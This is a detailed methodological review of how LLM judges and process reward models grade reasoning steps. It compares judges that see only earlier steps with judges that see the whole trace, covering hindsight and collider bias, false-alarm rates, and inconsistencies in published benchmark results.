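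The wording of the prompt can also make the verdicts depend on one another. *DreamPRM-1.5* (2025) includes a prompt that asks whether the solution is correct "up to the current step". After one error, the answer should be no for every later step, even those that follow from the step before. A judge answering this question is looking for the first error, and its verdicts after that error don't measure coherence.

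### Scoring every step in one reading

Lightman and colleagues' process reward model reads the whole solution once and produces a score after the last token of each step, so it needs neither repeated calls nor a conversation. In the 13-step example, this takes 880 tokens.

The later steps are in the input, but they can't affect the earlier scores. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from other tokens, and in most current models each token can draw only on those before it. The score for step 1 comes from the last token of step 1, which has no access to step 2, so deleting the rest of the solution wouldn't change the score. The same property makes caching possible.

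*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines the score for step t as r_t = f(s_t | q, s_<t), which has the same form as Do and colleagues' request. The derivative of this score with respect to any later step is zero. Zhang and colleagues consider this a weakness, so they add a second reading in reverse order to let later steps influence the scores.

The guarantee fails if the prompt puts the final answer before the trace, because the model can then use the answer when it scores each step. The guarantee also covers only what the model reads when scoring, so the labels it learned from may still reflect later events. Rollout labels, for example, depend on how the continuations end, as He and colleagues point out. A model of this kind also has to score each step immediately, without first writing out a check.

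A prompted judge usually has left-to-right attention as well, but it writes its verdicts after the end of the trace, when every step and the final answer are in its context. When it judges step 1 of the pen trace, that context already includes the statement that the shop takes in 162 dollars.

Several systems that grade step by step are full-trace judges because they can see later steps when grading earlier ones. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), the prompt instructs the judge to critique each step in turn and stop at the first error, but it shows the entire solution first. The judge in *VRPRM* (2025) reasons about the whole solution before it scores any step. *PRISM* gives the judge the proposed answer along with the steps and instructs it to grade each step "independently". The judge in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) must say whether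 each step is valid given the preceding ones, as a prefix-only judge would, but it does so after thinking about the full response. Such instructions may change how a judge uses the later steps, but the judge still sees them.

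## Does prefix-only judging agree better with human experts?

Do and colleagues tested Causal Stepwise Evaluation by comparing the grades of seven LLM judges with human labels on two small benchmarks. On average, the judges' grades matched the human labels more often when they graded each step from its prefix than when they read the whole trace. But for relevance and coherence, most of the gain came from the three smallest judges. The gain on correctness was larger, though part of it may reflect a difference in scoring.

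### The benchmarks and their labels

MRa-GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MRa-MATH contains competition problems. Each has 100 solutions written by language models, and half of the solutions have at least one wrong step. Do and colleagues took the solutions and their correctness labels from two older datasets, then hired six experts in mathematics education to add labels for relevance and coherence. Three experts worked on each benchmark, independently marking whether every step was relevant and whether it was coherent.

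At least some of the annotators who labeled correctness knew how the solutions ended. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the annotators of *MR-GSM8K* a reference solution, the whole trace and a note on whether the final answer was right. A solution with a wrong final answer automatically counted as flawed. The annotators marked only the first wrong step, which their manual defined as a departure from the path to the correct answer.

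In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) had undergraduates mark the first error in solutions to the competition problems. All these solutions reach the right answer, so an annotator or a judge has to find the flaw in the working. The code and data released with the paper, GAIR-NLP's *ReasonEval*, include one such solution. The problem is to find the smallest value of (x + y)(y + z) when x, y and z are positive and xyz(x + y + z) = 1. The third step replaces x + y + z with the cube root of xyz, which the condition doesn't allow. Several more invalid steps follow, but the solution still reaches the correct answer, 2.

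Do and colleagues don't say whether their six experts could see the later steps when labelling an earlier one. If they could, the relevance and coherence labels may contain hindsight bias too. That bias should help full-trace judges match the labels, so it can't easily explain why prefix-only judges matched them better. But it would make agreement with the experts a poorer guide to whether a step was justified when the model wrote it.

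The paper also doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so it's hard to tell how close the judges came to the best achievable score. Raw agreement would be a poor measure here, since most steps pass. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14 because nearly all the labels were the same.

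### Flawed solutions with right answers

In MRa-GSM8K, flawed solutions reach the right answer 52% of the time when every step is relevant and coherent, and 24% of the time otherwise. Do and colleagues couldn't repeat the comparison on MRa-MATH because every answer in it is right.

The gap may arise because some errors do more damage than others. An arithmetic slip may leave the plan intact, and the model may still recover, as it does in the pen problem when it writes 81 after the wrong product. A misread question can misdirect every later step. Do and colleagues take the gap as a sign that relevance and coherence help a model solve problems.

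The data are too limited to establish that. If the 50 flawed solutions split evenly between the two groups, 52% and 24% would be 13 and 6 out of 25, and a 95% interval for the gap would run from about 2 to 54 points. Solution length may also explain some of the gap. A single bad step puts a solution in the weaker group, so longer solutions are more likely to end up there, and they may also belong to harder problems. Hindsight could produce the same pattern, since the experts may have rated a solution's steps more generously if they saw that it ended well.

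The finding compares human labels with answers and involves no LLM judge, so it doesn't test prefix-only judging. But it does show where a judge guided by the answer could miss errors. About half of the flawed solutions that read well throughout also end in the right answer, so the judge would see no sign of the error in either the flow of the text or the result.

### Results by property and by judge

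Do and colleagues used a baseline they call Best-of-N, in which the judge sees the entire trace and the researchers sample eight responses. They scored both methods on accuracy, the share of steps where the judge matches the human label, and on macro-F1, which gives the rare failing steps as much weight as the common passing ones.

The results for Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest judge, show why both accuracy and macro-F1 are needed. When it graded relevance on MRa-GSM8K with the full trace visible, its accuracy was 0.896 but its macro-F1 was only 0.523. If a tenth of the steps fail, a judge that approves every step gets an accuracy of 0.90 and a macro-F1 of 0.47. Hiding the later steps lowered Phi's accuracy to 0.878 but raised its macro-F1 to 0.588, because Phi caught more of the failing steps.

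The table gives the average macro-F1 of all seven judges, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns separate the three judges with at most 8 billion parameters (Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) from the four stronger ones (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o).

| Benchmark | Property | Full trace | Prefix only | Gain, three small judges | Gain, four stronger judges |
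|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRa-GSM8K | Relevance | 0.648 | 0.682 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| MRa-GSM8K | Coherence | 0.674 | 0.701 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| MRa-GSM8K | Correctness | 0.625 | 0.726 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| MRa-MATH | Relevance | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| MRa-MATH | Coherence | 0.631 | 0.667 | 0.077 | 0.004 |
| MRa-MATH | Correctness | 0.685 | 0.761 | 0.155 | 0.016 |

Prefix-only judging has the higher average in every row, and it wins 35 of the 42 individual comparisons, with one tie. This is weaker evidence than 42 independent comparisons would be, because all the judges graded the same 200 solutions against the same labels, and four of the seven judges belong to the Qwen family. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

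On MRa-GSM8K, coherence has the smallest gain of the three properties, even though it is the one that full traces are supposed to inflate. On MRa-MATH, it gains slightly more than relevance and much less than correctness.

The stronger judges gained almost nothing from prefix-only judging on relevance and coherence in MRa-MATH, and some did better with the full trace. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.700 on coherence with the full trace and 0.681 with only the prefix. Qwen3-32B did better with the full trace on both relevance (0.698 against 0.693) and correctness (0.823 against 0.806). Averaged over the three properties, both judges did slightly better with the full trace on this benchmark. The only other cases where the full trace did better were Qwen2.5-7B on relevance in MRa-MATH, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-32B on coherence in MRa-GSM8K, the last by only 0.001.

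Do and colleagues attribute small models' larger gains to greater susceptibility to information leakage from later steps. If they are right, hiding those steps may matter little for current judges, which are far stronger than any of the seven. Researchers do use such models for prefix-only judging. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-5.6 to grade a candidate step's validity and progress from the problem and the prefix. But outcomes can still influence a strong judge, as Claude Fable 5's results in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment show.

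### Were the full-trace judges too generous?

If seeing the full trace makes steps look more coherent than they are, judges that see it should pass too many steps. Accuracy and macro-F1 don't show this directly, because both count missed flaws and false alarms as disagreements. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* reports a more informative, signed measure for each judge. It is the judge's average score minus the human score, so it is positive when the judge is lenient.

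The published scores do allow an indirect check. Let e be the share of steps on which the judge and the experts disagree, which is 1 minus the accuracy. Let u be the share of steps that the judge flags plus the share that the experts fail. If the scores pool all the steps in a benchmark, then

macro-F1 = 1 − e / (u(2 − u)).

This gives u when accuracy and macro-F1 are known. The experts' share is the same for both methods, so u can change only if the judge flags more or fewer steps.

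For GPT-4o on coherence in MRa-GSM8K, u rises from 0.203 with the full trace to 0.242 with only the prefix. The judge therefore flagged an additional 4% or so of all steps when it couldn't see what came next, as the leniency argument predicts. But the experts had also failed only some of these additional steps, equal to 1.5% of all steps. The rest were false alarms, so accuracy fell slightly, from 0.912 to 0.903. Zeng and colleagues' solutions average 8.3 steps, so 1.5% of the steps in 100 solutions is about a dozen steps.

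The coherence results are mixed across the seven judges. On MRa-GSM8K, five judges flagged more steps when later steps were hidden, and the average rose by 1.4 points. On MRa-MATH, three flagged more, three flagged fewer and one barely changed. The average fell by 1.4 points, almost entirely because of Llama 3 8B. Every solution in MRa-MATH reaches the right answer, so hindsight should have made full-trace judges most generous there.

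Some full-trace judges marked too many steps as irrelevant. The seven judges' scores together imply that the experts marked between 7% and 11% of the steps in MRa-GSM8K as irrelevant. Qwen3-32B flagged at least 13% when given the full trace. With the later steps hidden, it flagged about 6 percentage points fewer, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.687 to 0.732. A judge given the whole solution may mark a step irrelevant because no later step uses it, while an expert may accept the same step as a reasonable thing to try. The other three stronger judges also flagged fewer steps as irrelevant on this benchmark when given only the prefix.

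These are net changes, so they could hide larger effects that cancel out, with later text making some steps look better and others worse. They still give little support to the claim that showing judges the full trace generally inflates coherence scores.

### A mismatch in the correctness scores

The same equation raises a problem with the largest gains in the table. The share of steps a judge flags can differ by at most e from the share the labels mark as wrong, so the labelled share must lie between (u − e)/2 and (u + e)/2.

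For Qwen2.5-72B on MRa-GSM8K, the prefix-only scores imply that between 6% and 13% of the steps are wrong, while the full-trace scores imply between 22% and 47%. These ranges don't overlap, so the same set of labels can't have produced both sets of scores. The judge's results on MRa-MATH conflict in the same way, with 8% to 15% for prefix-only judging and 21% to 41% for full-trace judging. The relevance and coherence scores don't have this conflict.

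A possible explanation is that the older datasets record only the first error. GAIR-NLP's data format, for example, has a field for the number of the first wrong step but none for whether later steps are correct. To score a judge on every step, a researcher has to decide how to label the steps after the first error. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the first error comes at step 3.9 on average. If half the solutions are flawed, about 6% of all steps are wrong when only the first error counts, and about a third are wrong when every step from the first error onwards counts. These numbers fall inside the two ranges for MRa-GSM8K, so Do and colleagues may have scored the two methods under different rules.

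This inference fails if they averaged the scores another way, such as solution by solution. They don't explain how they converted first errors into step labels. Until that is clear, the rise from 0.625 to 0.726 on MRa-GSM8K isn't reliable evidence of better judging. GPT-4o is a partial exception because its two sets of scores on that benchmark are compatible. Its correctness score rose from 0.745 to 0.788.

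### What else differed between the two methods

Even where the labels match, the comparison changes several things at once. The full-trace judge gets a longer input than the prefix-only judge and has to assess a whole series of steps instead of one. Do and colleagues don't publish the judging prompts, so the instructions may also differ in how strict they are or how much reasoning they encourage.

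They also don't say how they combined the eight full-trace responses. A majority vote would reduce random errors and help the baseline, but selecting one response by some other rule might not.

The format alone could greatly affect a small model's accuracy. The model may lose its place in a long solution, attach a verdict to the wrong step or repeat the same verdict down the list. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on correctness in MRa-MATH was 50% with the full trace and 86% with only the prefix. The possible mismatch in labels makes that gap hard to interpret, but losing track of steps could lower accuracy, as could information leakage. A shorter input can also help by itself, as it did for GPT-4o on grade-school problems when Mukherjee and colleagues showed it only the premises.

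The experiment by Do and colleagues has no condition in which the judge grades one step at a time while seeing the full trace. If that judge matched the experts as well as the prefix-only judge did, the gain would come from grading steps separately. If it did as badly as the baseline, the gain would more likely come from hiding the later steps. A clean comparison would keep the prompt, the number of samples and the form of the verdict the same, and change only whether the judge sees the text after the step.

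## What changes when only the visibility of later steps is varied?

He et al. came close to the clean comparison missing from Do et al.'s experiment, though they studied coding agents rather than mathematical reasoning. They gave the same judge the same instructions but varied how much of the trace it received. The judge picked much later steps when given the full trace, though part of that shift may come from how they shortened the trace.

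### Blame moves later

The agent's task was to find the files relevant to a reported software problem. It received the report and a copy of the code, then searched and read until it named the files it thought needed changing. Each step in the trace is an action, such as a search, and its result. He and colleagues could score every run automatically because the correct files are those a reference fix modified.

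GPT-5.5 judged 70 runs of about 20 steps each under two conditions, picking one step per run in each condition. In one condition, it saw the whole trace and the outcome. In the other, it saw only the first 60% of the trace and no outcome. On a scale from 0 at the start of the full trace to 1 at the end, the average pick moved from 0.214 with the shortened trace to 0.751 with the full one, a shift of 0.537 (95% interval 0.459 to 0.610). With the full trace, the pick was later in 59 runs, the same in 10 and earlier in one.

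He and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three judges on 23 of the runs. The shift was 0.534 for GPT-5.5, 0.435 for Qwen3.6-plus and 0.394 for Qwen3-coder-plus, a model specialised for code. All three intervals exclude zero, so the pattern isn't limited to one judge.

### Why later events can bias an estimate

He and colleagues expected this shift because of a rule in causal inference. They were after a step's effect on the outcome, given its prefix, and two chains of influence matter here:

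- step → later steps → outcome
- chance events later in the run → later steps → outcome

A language model usually chooses its next action partly at random. If a researcher restarts it many times from the same prefix, its next action will vary, and that variation is independent of later chance events. The restarts therefore work like a randomised trial, and comparing the average outcomes after each action gives the effect of choosing one over another.

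The comparison can go wrong if the researcher also selects runs by what happened later. Suppose an agent makes either a precise search or a vague one, with equal probability. Independently, in half the runs, it later notices a clue to the right file. These invented figures describe 400 runs from one prefix:

| Search | Notices the clue? | Runs | Opens the right file | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
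| Precise | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Precise | No | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Vague | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Vague | No | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A precise search raises the agent's success rate by 25 percentage points, from 50% after a vague search to 75%. But among the 300 runs in which the agent opened the right file, the success rate is 75% after a precise search and 100% after a vague one, so the precise search appears to do harm. This happens because an agent with a vague search reaches the file only if it notices the clue, and an agent that notices the clue always succeeds.

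Opening the file is a collider, an event with two separate causes. Selecting runs by whether the file was opened creates a link between those causes that didn't exist before. He et al. call the late shift "collider bias" because a full-trace judge sees later actions and the outcome, all consequences of the earlier step.

Holding later steps fixed can also hide an effect completely. If a search matters only because it leads the agent to the right file, the search makes no difference among runs in which the agent opened that file, and opening the file gets all the credit. This explains why the shift might favour late steps, but the direction of the shift doesn't follow from the rule about colliders alone.

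If either of two mistakes could explain a failure, a judge that finds the late one may also suspect the early one less. Psychologists call this "explaining away", and *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that most language models do it more strongly than people. The inference is sound when the judge can't inspect the early step, but it becomes a problem when the judge can read that step and relies on the inference instead of checking it.

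### When the rule doesn't apply

The rule concerns the average effect of a step across possible continuations. Someone debugging a finished run may instead want to know whether that particular run would have gone differently. For example, if the agent made a vague search but still noticed the clue and succeeded, a more precise search would not have changed the outcome. You can see this only by reading the later part of the trace.

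In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish two versions of a step's effect. One resamples the random events in the rest of the run, while the other keeps those that actually occurred. They also define the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a better action would have prevented the failure, given that the run failed. A judge that uses later events to estimate such a quantity isn't making a statistical mistake.

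The right correction can recover even the average effect from outcomes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that compares how often the agent took an action, given what followed, with how often it normally takes that action. In the table, 250 of the 400 runs succeed (62.5%), and 60% of those began with a precise search, compared with 50% of all runs. Multiplying 62.5% by 60/50 gives 75%, the true success rate after a precise search. A judge that reads the whole trace has no such correction built in, though it might understand the task well enough not to need one.

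### The shortened trace could favour early steps

The judge with the shortened trace could still see later steps when judging earlier ones, so it wasn't doing prefix-only judging as defined here. If it picked a step 21% of the way through, it had seen everything up to the 60% mark. It also couldn't pick any of the last 40% of steps, because it never saw them.

That restriction alone would produce a shift. A judge picking steps at random would average 0.30 with the shortened trace and 0.50 with the full one, a shift of 0.20. He and colleagues predicted a shift of 0.15 to 0.30 before the experiment, so random picking would have met their prediction. A judge that always picked a step three-quarters of the way through the trace it saw would shift by 0.30.

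The observed shift is larger than either. But suppose a judge ranks all the steps by importance, and later text never changes the ranking. If its top choice is in the first 60% of the trace, it picks the same step in both conditions. Otherwise, it has to pick an earlier step when the trace is shortened. Seeing the full trace can therefore leave its pick unchanged or move it later, but never earlier.

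The 70 runs show almost exactly that pattern. He and colleagues report a sign test with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶, but the test assumes that, without bias, moves in either direction are equally likely. A fixed ranking would break that assumption and could produce a shift of any size, depending on where the judge's second choices lie.

He et al. had noticed a similar problem in their first design, which cut the trace just before the step that their reruns had identified as most important. They replaced it with a fixed cut at 60%, which doesn't depend on the reruns but still limits which steps the judge of the cut trace can pick. To give both judges the same choices, a study could have them pick from the first 60% of steps while showing only one of them the rest. Separating the effect of the later steps from that of the outcome would require a further condition, since the full-trace judge saw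 both.

Position may also matter for other reasons. *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini rated later steps in reasoning traces much more harshly than their true labels warranted. A judge with this bias would fault late steps whenever it could see them, even if seeing them didn't change how it rated the early ones.

### What the full-trace judge picked

In 90% of the runs, the full-trace judge picked a step that used a correct file or revealed one in its results, though only 41% of all steps did so. Among these steps, the judge preferred late ones. Its picks averaged 0.746 on a scale where random choice would average 0.5.

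Position alone doesn't explain the judge's picks. Always choosing the last relevant step would have matched the judge in 24% of runs, and always choosing the final step in 17%, compared with about 5% for a random step. The judge may still prefer relevant steps partly because they come later, since an agent has to find the right files before it can work with them. He and colleagues give no comparable figure for the judge with the shortened trace, so it isn't clear how much the later text contributed.

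In the repeat with three judges, GPT-5.5 and the code-specialised Qwen model each picked relevant steps 83% of the time, against a base rate of 44%. The general Qwen model picked them 57% of the time, not clearly above the base rate. The judges were more consistent in moving their picks later than in picking relevant steps.

He and colleagues describe these picks as blame, but only 19 of the 70 runs failed. In a successful run, a judge asked which step mattered most could reasonably pick the one where the agent found the right file. The paper doesn't print the judge's instructions, so it's hard to tell whether the judge was asked to find mistakes or turning points.

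### Which step really mattered?

A shift shows that the two judges disagree, but not which is right. To find out, He and colleagues tried to measure the effects of steps by rerunning the agent. They restored a run to a chosen point, let the agent continue eight times and averaged the share of correct files it found. The change in this average from one point to the next estimates what the steps in between contributed. When the agent took the same action every time, they substituted a different one and ran that too.

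The reruns gave estimates of 190 effects across 38 runs, using 1,901 continuations. About 5% of the effects were significant before correction for multiple tests, about what chance alone would produce, and none were significant after it. The reruns therefore can't show which judge was right.

The steps may still have had an effect, because eight continuations are enough to detect only very large differences. If each continuation either succeeded or failed, even 8 successes against 4 wouldn't be significant before correction (p = 0.08 on Fisher's exact test). He and colleagues also found that the spread of results depended much more on the task than on the step, which would make single steps hard to distinguish. The full-trace judge and the reruns pointed to different steps in 97% of runs, but He and colleagues withdrew this as evidence of bias because a noisy reference would disagree with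 almost any judge.

Reruns can also make an early, irrelevant step appear to matter. As Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay*, restarting from that step also gives the agent another chance at every later decision. In Mahale's four-step example, a step with no influence and the decisive step after it both get an effect of −0.50. The subtraction used by He et al. avoids this error, because the average outcome is the same just before and just after a step with no influence. But Mahale also shows that a decisive step can get an effect of exactly zero if its direct influence cancels its influence through later steps.

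Some failures may have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that reruns could confirm such a step in only 11.1% of failures on the agent benchmark τ-bench. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) got clearer results by testing repairs. It used 62 failed runs from a simulated retail back office, chosen because the agents failed consistently. A model picked a step and supplied one replacement action, and the original agent continued from there five times. The score was the resulting success rate minus the success rate when the agent's own action was replayed at the same point, so the model got no credit for recoveries the agent would have made anyway.

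GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could see the whole failed run, and by 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live and could intervene once. Its live interventions came 31% of the way through on average, and in 40% of the runs it intervened before the point it chose when it could see the whole run. The later points it chose were often better places for a repair. Three other models showed no detectable difference between the two settings.

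The live task was also harder in other ways, since the model didn't know that the run would fail and could intervene only before an irreversible action. In addition, a good place for a repair may not be where the first error occurred. An agent may misread a policy early and still succeed if it rereads the policy just before issuing a refund. A judge that picks the refund step has found a useful place for a repair but missed the first error.

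### The same action with and without its future

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, avoided the problem of steps that one judge can't choose by giving the judge a particular action and asking whether it had contributed usefully to the goal. For the same action and question, the judge saw either the trace up to that action or the whole trace, with any explicit label of success removed.

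The agents worked in ALFWorld, a simulated household that they control with text commands. Liu and colleagues first looked at situations where an agent was about to do things in the wrong order, such as putting a mug on a table before heating it. All six judges gave the next action a higher average score when they saw the whole trace than when they saw only the prefix. For one judge, JEV, the average rose from 0.41 to 0.59.

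The increase could reflect hindsight bias or better judgment. Liu and colleagues included only actions from runs that later succeeded, so a judge that became more generous whenever a run ended well would produce the same increase.

One of their examples suggests that generosity isn't the whole explanation. An agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV's scores for three of the actions changed as follows:

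| Action | Score with the prefix | Score with the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| Looking around a second time | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Putting the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Opening the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Showing the later steps lowered the score of a wasted action and raised the score of a necessary one. Across 167 runs, showing the whole trace moved each action an average of 3.3 places from its original position in JEV's ranking, while showing only the action's immediate result moved it 1.95 places.

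These results show that later text affects verdicts even when both judges grade the same action. But Liu and colleagues asked whether the action was useful, and later steps are fair evidence of that. They didn't ask whether what the agent knew at the time justified the action.

### Late blame and hidden early errors

If a judge can name only one step, and seeing the whole trace leads it to name a late one, a developer won't learn about an earlier mistake. Yeadon and colleagues found a related pattern in physics solutions with labelled errors, where judges given the true answer more often named a step after the first mistake. The study by He and colleagues has no such labels, so judges that picked late steps may have missed real errors or correctly ignored harmless steps.

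Late picks also don't show that the judge found the early steps more coherent. In the pen problem, a judge with the whole trace might name step 2 because 81 doesn't follow from 98. It may have accepted the wrong product in step 1 because the final answer is right, which would be the leniency that Do and colleagues describe. Or it may have detected that 12 × 8 isn't 98 but treated the contradiction in step 2 as more serious. Only a separate coherence rating for step 1, with and without the later text, would distinguish these two cases.

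## Do step-by-step judges find errors better than judges who read everything?

Step-by-step judges sometimes catch more errors than judges who read the whole trace, but they also have more chances to flag correct steps. In a long solution, those false alarms can outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. Four studies have used both kinds of judging, and their results differ on which one identifies the faulty step more often. All four changed both the question the judge was asked and the amount of text it saw.

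### One planted error per solution

Mittal and Arike planted one error in each of their 450 sound mathematics solutions. They had a language model rewrite a middle step so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three judges then did two tasks. In the first, they saw the rewritten step and the steps before it, and had to say whether the rewritten step followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to name the first step that didn't follow, or report that every step did. The judges also did both tasks on the original solutions, which gave the false alarm rates.

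| Judge | Prefix: catches the bad step | Prefix: flags a sound step | Full trace: reports an error | Full trace: names the exact step | Full trace: flags a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The accuracies of about 60% and 90% come from tasks of different difficulty, so they don't show that hiding the later steps improved accuracy by that much. In the first task, the researchers had already picked out the suspicious step, and random guessing would have caught half of the errors. In the second, the judge had to search a median of 13 steps, where a random guess would be right about 8% of the time.

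When full-trace judges reported an error, they tended to place it too early. On average, GPT-4.1 guessed 0.82 steps before the planted error, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.44 steps and o4-mini 1.20 steps. By contrast, the full-trace judges tested by He and colleagues favoured late steps when they had to pick one from an agent's run. Mittal and Arike suggest that their own judges stopped at the first step that looked suspicious. That fits the high false alarm rates, since a judge that flags about half of all perfect solutions will often flag a step before the planted error. No prefix-only judge did the search task, so the early guesses don't show how seeing the later steps affected the results.

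The prompts printed for these two tasks include the steps but not the question. A prefix-only judge might therefore flag a sound step for using a number that appears only in the question. A full-trace judge can often work out the question from the rest of the solution, so the omission probably hurts the prefix-only judge more.

### How false alarms add up

If a judge wrongly flags a share *f* of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a sound solution of *n* steps at least once is

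1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For o4-mini, with *f* = 0.104 and 13 steps, this comes to 1 − 0.896¹³ = 0.76. Judging step by step, it would flag 76% of sound solutions, compared with the 40% it flagged when reading them whole. The figure would be 79% for GPT-4.1 and 99% for DeepSeek-V3.1. To match the 40%, o4-mini would need a false alarm rate of 3.9% per step, and to flag only one sound solution in ten, it would need a rate of 0.8%.

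False alarms also make it harder to locate a real error, because a judge that stops at its first flag must approve every sound step before the bad one. In a 13-step solution, Mittal and Arike's planted error could be anywhere from step 4 to step 11. Averaged over those positions, o4-mini would reach the planted step without a false alarm 51% of the time and flag it in 92% of those cases, so it would identify the right step in about 47% of flawed solutions. With the full trace, it identified the right step in 68%. The same calculation gives 39% for GPT-4.1 and 13% for DeepSeek-V3.1, also well below their full-trace scores.

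These estimates assume that a judge's false alarms are independent from one step to the next. If they all fell in the same few solutions, perhaps because of awkward wording, o4-mini would flag only 10.4% of sound solutions. The per-step rates also come only from middle steps, and the missing question may have inflated them.

An older study, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), did have judges check every step. It introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces on tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. With one prompt, judges saw the whole trace and had to locate the first mistake. With another, they saw the trace up to a given step and had to say whether that step was correct, and the first step they called incorrect counted as their answer. The second prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39.8% to 52.9% and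 also helped the other three models tested with both prompts.

But about 85% of the scored traces had wrong answers, so the total mostly reflected how well the judges caught mistakes. The longest traces, averaging 24.5 steps, come from a task about closing brackets in the right order. On these, step-by-step prompting raised the share of flawed traces in which GPT-4 located the mistake from 7% to 41%, but lowered the share of sound traces it cleared from 98% to 79%. On those figures, step-by-step prompting gives more right verdicts overall as long as fewer than about 63% of the traces are sound.

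By the formula, clearing 79% of sound traces implies a false alarm rate of about 1% per step. When a third prompt had GPT-4 reason in writing before each verdict, it located 44% of the mistakes but cleared only 14% of the sound traces, which implies a false alarm rate of about 8% per step. These rates come from a few dozen sound traces and a model that is several generations old. Tyen and colleagues suggest that the false alarms result from the number of calls, since each call gives the judge another chance to find fault.

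### Is the judge better or just stricter?

A judge can catch more errors simply by rejecting more steps. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed how readily a judge rejects steps without changing the text it read. They took flawed solutions that a model had checked several times, sometimes accepting the bad step and sometimes rejecting it, and compared the model's internal states just before it wrote about that step. Adding the average difference between the two cases to the model's state during new checks made it stricter, so it found more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect.

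Hiding later steps could also change how strict a judge is. A fair comparison would set both judges to the same false alarm rate and then count the errors each one catches, but none of the four studies did this.

### Steps that are missing

Mittal and Arike also tested whether full-trace judges notice missing reasoning. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4, where 3 means most of the relevant steps are present. At 70%, which removes six steps from a 13-step solution, the judges still gave average scores of 2.95, 3.29 and 2.91. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.17 when it could compare the shortened solution with the original.

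The scoring prompt may have led to generous scores, because it states that the exercise covers only problems the model solved correctly. Mittal and Arike didn't give this task to a prefix-only judge. Such a judge might notice a gap when it reaches a step that relies on a deleted result, but it could also use the question to fill the gap.

People also find omissions hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each read one explanation of a moral judgment about an illustrated scenario. They reported an error in 69% of explanations containing a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 16% of those with no flaw. Six AI models caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. Unlike a contradiction, an omission leaves no faulty text for the reader to point to. Some readers may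 also have considered the missing step too obvious to need stating.

The prompt's wording greatly affected how many omissions the judges caught. With a general prompt, they caught 31%. A prompt that listed the possible error types raised this to 79%, while the false alarm rate on flawless explanations stayed at 20%. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The judges could read the whole explanation every time, so hiding later steps did not cause these differences.

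### Which step made the agents fail?

The best-known comparison of the two methods, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), uses 184 logs of teams of AI agents failing to answer real-world questions. Its benchmark, Who&When, labels the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

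GPT-4o judged the logs in three ways. In all-at-once judging, it read the entire log and named the agent and step at fault. In step-by-step judging, it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In binary search, it repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Each cell below gives the percentage of agents named correctly, then the percentage of steps. The short logs have at most 10 steps and the long ones up to 130.

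| Method | Short logs, true answer given | Short logs, no answer | Long logs, true answer given | Long logs, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 / 19.1 | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 / 12.5 | 51.1 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 5.3 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 25.5 | 26.0 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 7.0 | 32.8 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 24.0 | 30.1 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 36.2 / 6.9 |

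All-at-once judging identified the agent at fault far more often than step-by-step judging, which was better at identifying the faulty step. But both methods scored very low on steps. On short logs, all-at-once judging identified the step less often than random choice would, and so did step-by-step judging when it wasn't given the true answer. The percentages for long logs fit a total of 57 or 58 logs, so step-by-step judging found four correct steps and all-at-once judging found three when given the true answer, compared with five and two without it.

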